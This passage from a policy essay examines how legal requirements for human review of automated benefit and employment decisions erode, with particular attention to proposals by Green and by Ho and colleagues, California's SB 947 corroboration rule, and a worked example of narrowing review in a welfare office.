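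A waiver should have an end date and a stated measure of success, with a comparison group that keeps the old procedure. The agency should have to publish the results before anyone can renew the waiver, and someone outside the agency should decide on renewal, since the agency saves money while the waiver lasts. Congress's pandemic waiver for unemployment staff had an end date and lapsed, whereas poultry plants have been running under line-speed waivers since 2014. However, automatic expiry also ends waivers that work well, perhaps after the agency has let its experienced staff go.

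Somebody must also be able to sue when an agency ignores the requirement. Claimants seldom find out that nobody read their file, and those who do may have to sue individually. In the federal case over Michigan's fraud system, the claimants could not sue as a class because their situations differed too much. Four plaintiffs remained, and the appeals court held that the agency supervisors they were suing had immunity. A statute could make the agency itself the defendant and let a union or an advocacy group challenge its review practice as a whole. In American federal courts, such a group would still need members harmed by the practice. The group would also need records of review times, override rates and the results of seeded tests, so the statute should require the agency to publish them.

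The remedy for skipping a required human decision has to cost the agency more than skipping it saves. Courts have achieved this with tax penalties by cancelling any that lack the required approval, but this also lets off people who deserved the penalty. A milder remedy would suit benefits. An agency that could not show that a caseworker had really reviewed a refusal would have to pay the claimant until one had. A claimant who did not qualify would gain only a few weeks of benefits.

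### Approving the system before it decides anything

None of these measures addresses whether the agency should be using the software. Green thinks human oversight distracts legislators from that question, and he proposes a two-stage process called *institutional oversight*.

In the first stage, the agency writes a report justifying the algorithm before adopting it. The report must show that the use does not cross a red line, such as police facial recognition, which Green would ban however accurate it became. It must also show that the algorithm suits the decision, judged by discretion and reliability. If people are to oversee the algorithm, the agency needs evidence that they can. Green suggests testing this first with members of the public in a laboratory, which is quick and exposes obvious problems, and then with the officials who will do the work. The agency may go ahead only if the algorithm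 improves the officials' decisions and they can perform the oversight expected of them. It must then keep monitoring, because the way officials use an algorithm can change over time.

In the second stage, the agency publishes the report, and the public or an elected body must approve it before the system runs. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires departments to get the city council's approval for surveillance technology after discussion at a public meeting. For state and federal agencies, he would adapt the notice-and-comment process.

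This puts the burden of proof on the agency, since Green would presume that human oversight does not work until shown otherwise. If a system harms people, the officials who chose it also have a signed justification to defend and cannot so easily blame a caseworker.

The proposal is vulnerable to some of the problems it is meant to solve. Federal agencies have often found ways to skip notice and comment, and an agency in a hurry could describe new software as a minor update of something already approved. Public approval can also make a bad system look legitimate, which is Green's own complaint about human reviewers. A city council might approve software that is harsh on benefit claimants, who are a minority and may not vote in large numbers. Green acknowledges that strong public participation in such decisions is still an open challenge. His demand for evidence before adoption survives these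 objections better than his public vote does, because opponents can test a false claim in a published report.

### Evaluation as part of due process

Ho and colleagues arrive at a similar demand for evidence through constitutional law. The US Constitution forbids the government to take away someone's property, including benefits they are entitled to, without due process. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case about disability benefits, judges decide how much procedure is due by weighing three things:

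- what the person stands to lose;
- the risk that the present procedure will take it away wrongly, and how far another safeguard would reduce that risk;
- the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard.

Weighing the second item requires knowing how often the procedure goes wrong. An agency that installs software without measuring its mistakes cannot tell whether a caseworker's review would prevent enough of them to be worth the money. Ho and colleagues conclude that "evaluation is due process", and that an agency that adopts AI without evaluating it probably also acts arbitrarily under the Administrative Procedure Act. They add that testing a whole system protects people who never appeal, while one claimant's lawsuit may not.

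The argument applies to human decisions too. Ho and colleagues compare Missouri's interviews with Michigan's fraud system. Michigan recklessly automated its decisions without testing them, and a state court found that they violated the Michigan constitution. Missouri kept an overloaded human procedure and was also taken to court over due process.

They acknowledge that if every tool needs exhaustive testing, agencies may avoid useful software and keep a failing manual system. They therefore propose matching the testing to the stakes. Software that turns scanned forms into text might need only spot checks, while software that decides claims would need field trials and continuing audits. They would also exempt small pilots from the full requirements if the agency monitored them and had a safe fallback procedure.

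The other objection is that testing the machine seems unfair when nobody tests the call centre it replaces. Ho and colleagues accept that this could favour a bad status quo. They want agencies to measure their staff as well, and would let an agency without such figures collect them during the pilot. This answers the objection well, though it doubles part of the work.

The legal argument for evaluation is weaker than the practical one. Ho and colleagues concede that judges are generally reluctant to order agencies to conduct evaluations under the Administrative Procedure Act. In the federal Michigan case, the judges focused on the notices claimants received and said little about how the agency designed or supervised the system. Evaluation also favours what an agency can count. Ho and colleagues would track accuracy, waiting times and whether claimants understand their rights, but no test score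 measures a caseworker's willingness to refuse an unlawful order.

A duty to evaluate can also become a matter of filling in a form. California requires its departments to evaluate large contracts for computer services after the work is done. On the official form, they tick yes or no for whether the work was on time, within budget and in line with the contract's other requirements. An outside auditor makes it harder for an evaluation to be this superficial. In 1989 the IRS tried a program that guided helpline staff through the questions to ask a caller, and early results suggested that accuracy had risen by 21 percentage points. GAO then found that the IRS had not considered whether staff used the program properly, or at all. The White House budget office refused to fund the experiment further without more testing.

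### California's corroboration test

California's SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", is a recent attempt to require a human check by law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. It regulates how employers discipline and dismiss staff. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), defines an employer to include all branches of state government, cities, counties, school and transit districts, and any other governmental entity. The University of California is included only if its regents agree. The Act does not regulate how governments treat the public, so it would protect a caseworker whom a county wanted to dismiss but not the claimants whose files she handles.

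An employer may not rely "solely" on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone. If it relies "primarily" on the system's output, it must "direct a human to corroborate the decision". The reviewer may check the output against the data behind it or against other relevant evidence, such as personnel files and witness interviews. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

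The weak point is the word "or". Suppose the clock on a bus is wrong, so a transit district's tracking system records the driver as leaving the depot late on five mornings and recommends dismissing him. A manager opens the tracking data, sees five late departures and confirms the decision. She appears to have satisfied the Act, although the data she checked contains the same mistake that led to the recommendation. If the Act had required her to check a source that the system did not use, she might have asked the driver or looked at the depot's gate records.

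Earlier versions were stricter. One would have required a human reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation" whenever the system's output was used to assist a decision, according to a California Legislature analysis. By June, the investigation was required only when a decision relied primarily on the output, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026). The enacted version replaced the investigation with corroboration. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), which tracks the amendments, shows that legislators also deleted workers' right to sue for damages and allowed, rather than required, the Labor Commissioner to enforce the Act.

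The cuts were probably meant to get the bill past business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed it, and past Newsom, who had vetoed a broader bill the year before. Elletson (2025), in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, quotes Newsom's complaint about "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses that used "even the most innocuous tools". A drafter who insists on every safeguard may end up with no law. The pressure to cut costs begins well before an agency has to comply.

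Some of the remaining gaps would have been easy to close. The National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026) points out that the Act does not define "primarily relies". An employer could have a supervisor glance at each recommendation, claim that it had relied mainly on the supervisor's judgment, and skip both the corroboration and the written notice that a dismissed employee would otherwise receive. The Act also does not specify how much time, training or authority the reviewer should have. It bans retaliation against employees who use their rights or help to enforce the Act, but does not mention reviewers who decline to corroborate a recommendation.

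The best part of the drafting is the rule on the burden of proof. Once somebody shows that an employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. The burden belongs with the employer because the employer holds the records. But the clause refers to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", wording left over from earlier versions, while the rest of the Act refers to discipline and termination, so an employer could argue that the clause does not cover dismissals. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, a small sum for a large employer, although the Commissioner or a public prosecutor can also seek injunctions and punitive damages in court.

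### Matching safeguards to the ways rules erode

No single safeguard addresses every way a human-only requirement can lose its effect. For each of these ways, the table lists something an auditor could look for and a measure that would help.

| How the rule erodes | Warning sign | Safeguard | Cost of the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| An official signs what others have decided | The official cannot explain why similar cases ended differently | A recorded first judgment, with the official's own reasons | Much of the time that the software would have saved |
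| Contractors or software take over the earlier steps | Reviewers rarely open original documents or contact anyone | Access to the full file and authority to gather new facts | Longer reviews |
| Each decision gets less time | Review times fall as caseloads rise | A caseload ceiling with matching funds | More staff, or a backlog |
| Reviewers stop disagreeing | Overrides fall far below the error rate that audits find | Seeded errors and protection for overriding | Staff time to prepare tests, and some bad overrides |
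| The law exempts decisions that no human touches | Staff leave objections unread | An exemption limited to simple recorded facts, and a duty to read every objection | Time spent on weak objections |
| Temporary waivers become permanent | Renewals without published results | Automatic expiry and an outside decision on renewal | Disruption when a useful waiver ends |
| Someone changes the software's settings | Refusals jump after an update | Official approval and publication of each change | Slower updates, and hints for fraudsters |

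Several of these signs have innocent explanations. Review times may fall because the office has received simpler claims, and refusals may jump because the legislature has tightened the rules. An auditor should treat a sign as a reason to read a sample of files.

### Fewer decisions, properly checked

Nearly every entry in the last column of that table is a burden on agencies, and such burdens are what drove them to workarounds in the first place. A legislature that adds all seven safeguards to a rule covering every claim may therefore make the rule stricter but increase evasion. It can avoid this by reserving fewer decisions for humans to offset the added burden.

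In a hypothetical week, the welfare office discussed earlier has 142 staff hours for 300 claims. The software proposes 60 refusals and 240 approvals, and 12 of each are wrong. It also flags 20 of the approvals as unusual, including 4 of the wrong ones. The office can review every claim quickly, or spend an hour on each refusal and flagged approval and leave the other approvals unreviewed. Caseworkers are assumed to catch half of the mistakes they review quickly and three-quarters of those they review for an hour, and never to overturn a correct proposal.

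| | Review all 300 claims | Review 60 refusals and 20 flagged approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes for each review | 28 | 60 |
| Staff hours | 142 | 80 |
| Share of mistakes caught (assumed) | 50% | 75% |
| Wrong refusals that remain | 6 | 3 |
| Wrong approvals that remain | 6 | 9 |

The narrower rule leaves the total number of mistakes unchanged, but it halves the wrong refusals and frees 62 hours. The office could use 22 of those hours to decide a tenth of the unreviewed approvals from scratch and learn how often the software is wrong. That would leave 40 hours for appeals, seeded tests and phone calls to claimants.

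The narrower rule is better if a wrong refusal does more harm than a wrong approval and if extra time helps reviewers catch more mistakes. If caseworkers still caught only half of the mistakes with an hour per file, 6 wrong refusals and 10 wrong approvals would remain, and the office would have gained only time. The office can check whether extra time helps by running seeded tests at both speeds before it changes the rule.

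An office that makes few decisions doesn't need to make this trade, and it is safer to reserve all of them for humans. The trade is also a bad one when approvals cause the serious harm, as with search warrants.

Even in the welfare office, the narrower rule has drawbacks. Nobody checks most approvals, so some people will receive money they are not entitled to, and the agency may demand it back after they have spent it. Fewer claimants will have a person consider their case. Caseworkers will also be less able to stop a minister from misusing the system. He could have the software approve ineligible claims in a district whose votes he needs, and no caseworker would see them. Publishing every change to the software's settings reduces that danger but does not remove it.

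A finance ministry will also be tempted to cut the freed hours from the budget. If it cuts 62 hours of staff time as soon as the narrower rule takes effect, the office will lose the wider rule and get few of the safeguards in return. A legislature that narrows the rule should therefore set the funding for each reserved decision, including the cost of testing, in the same statute.
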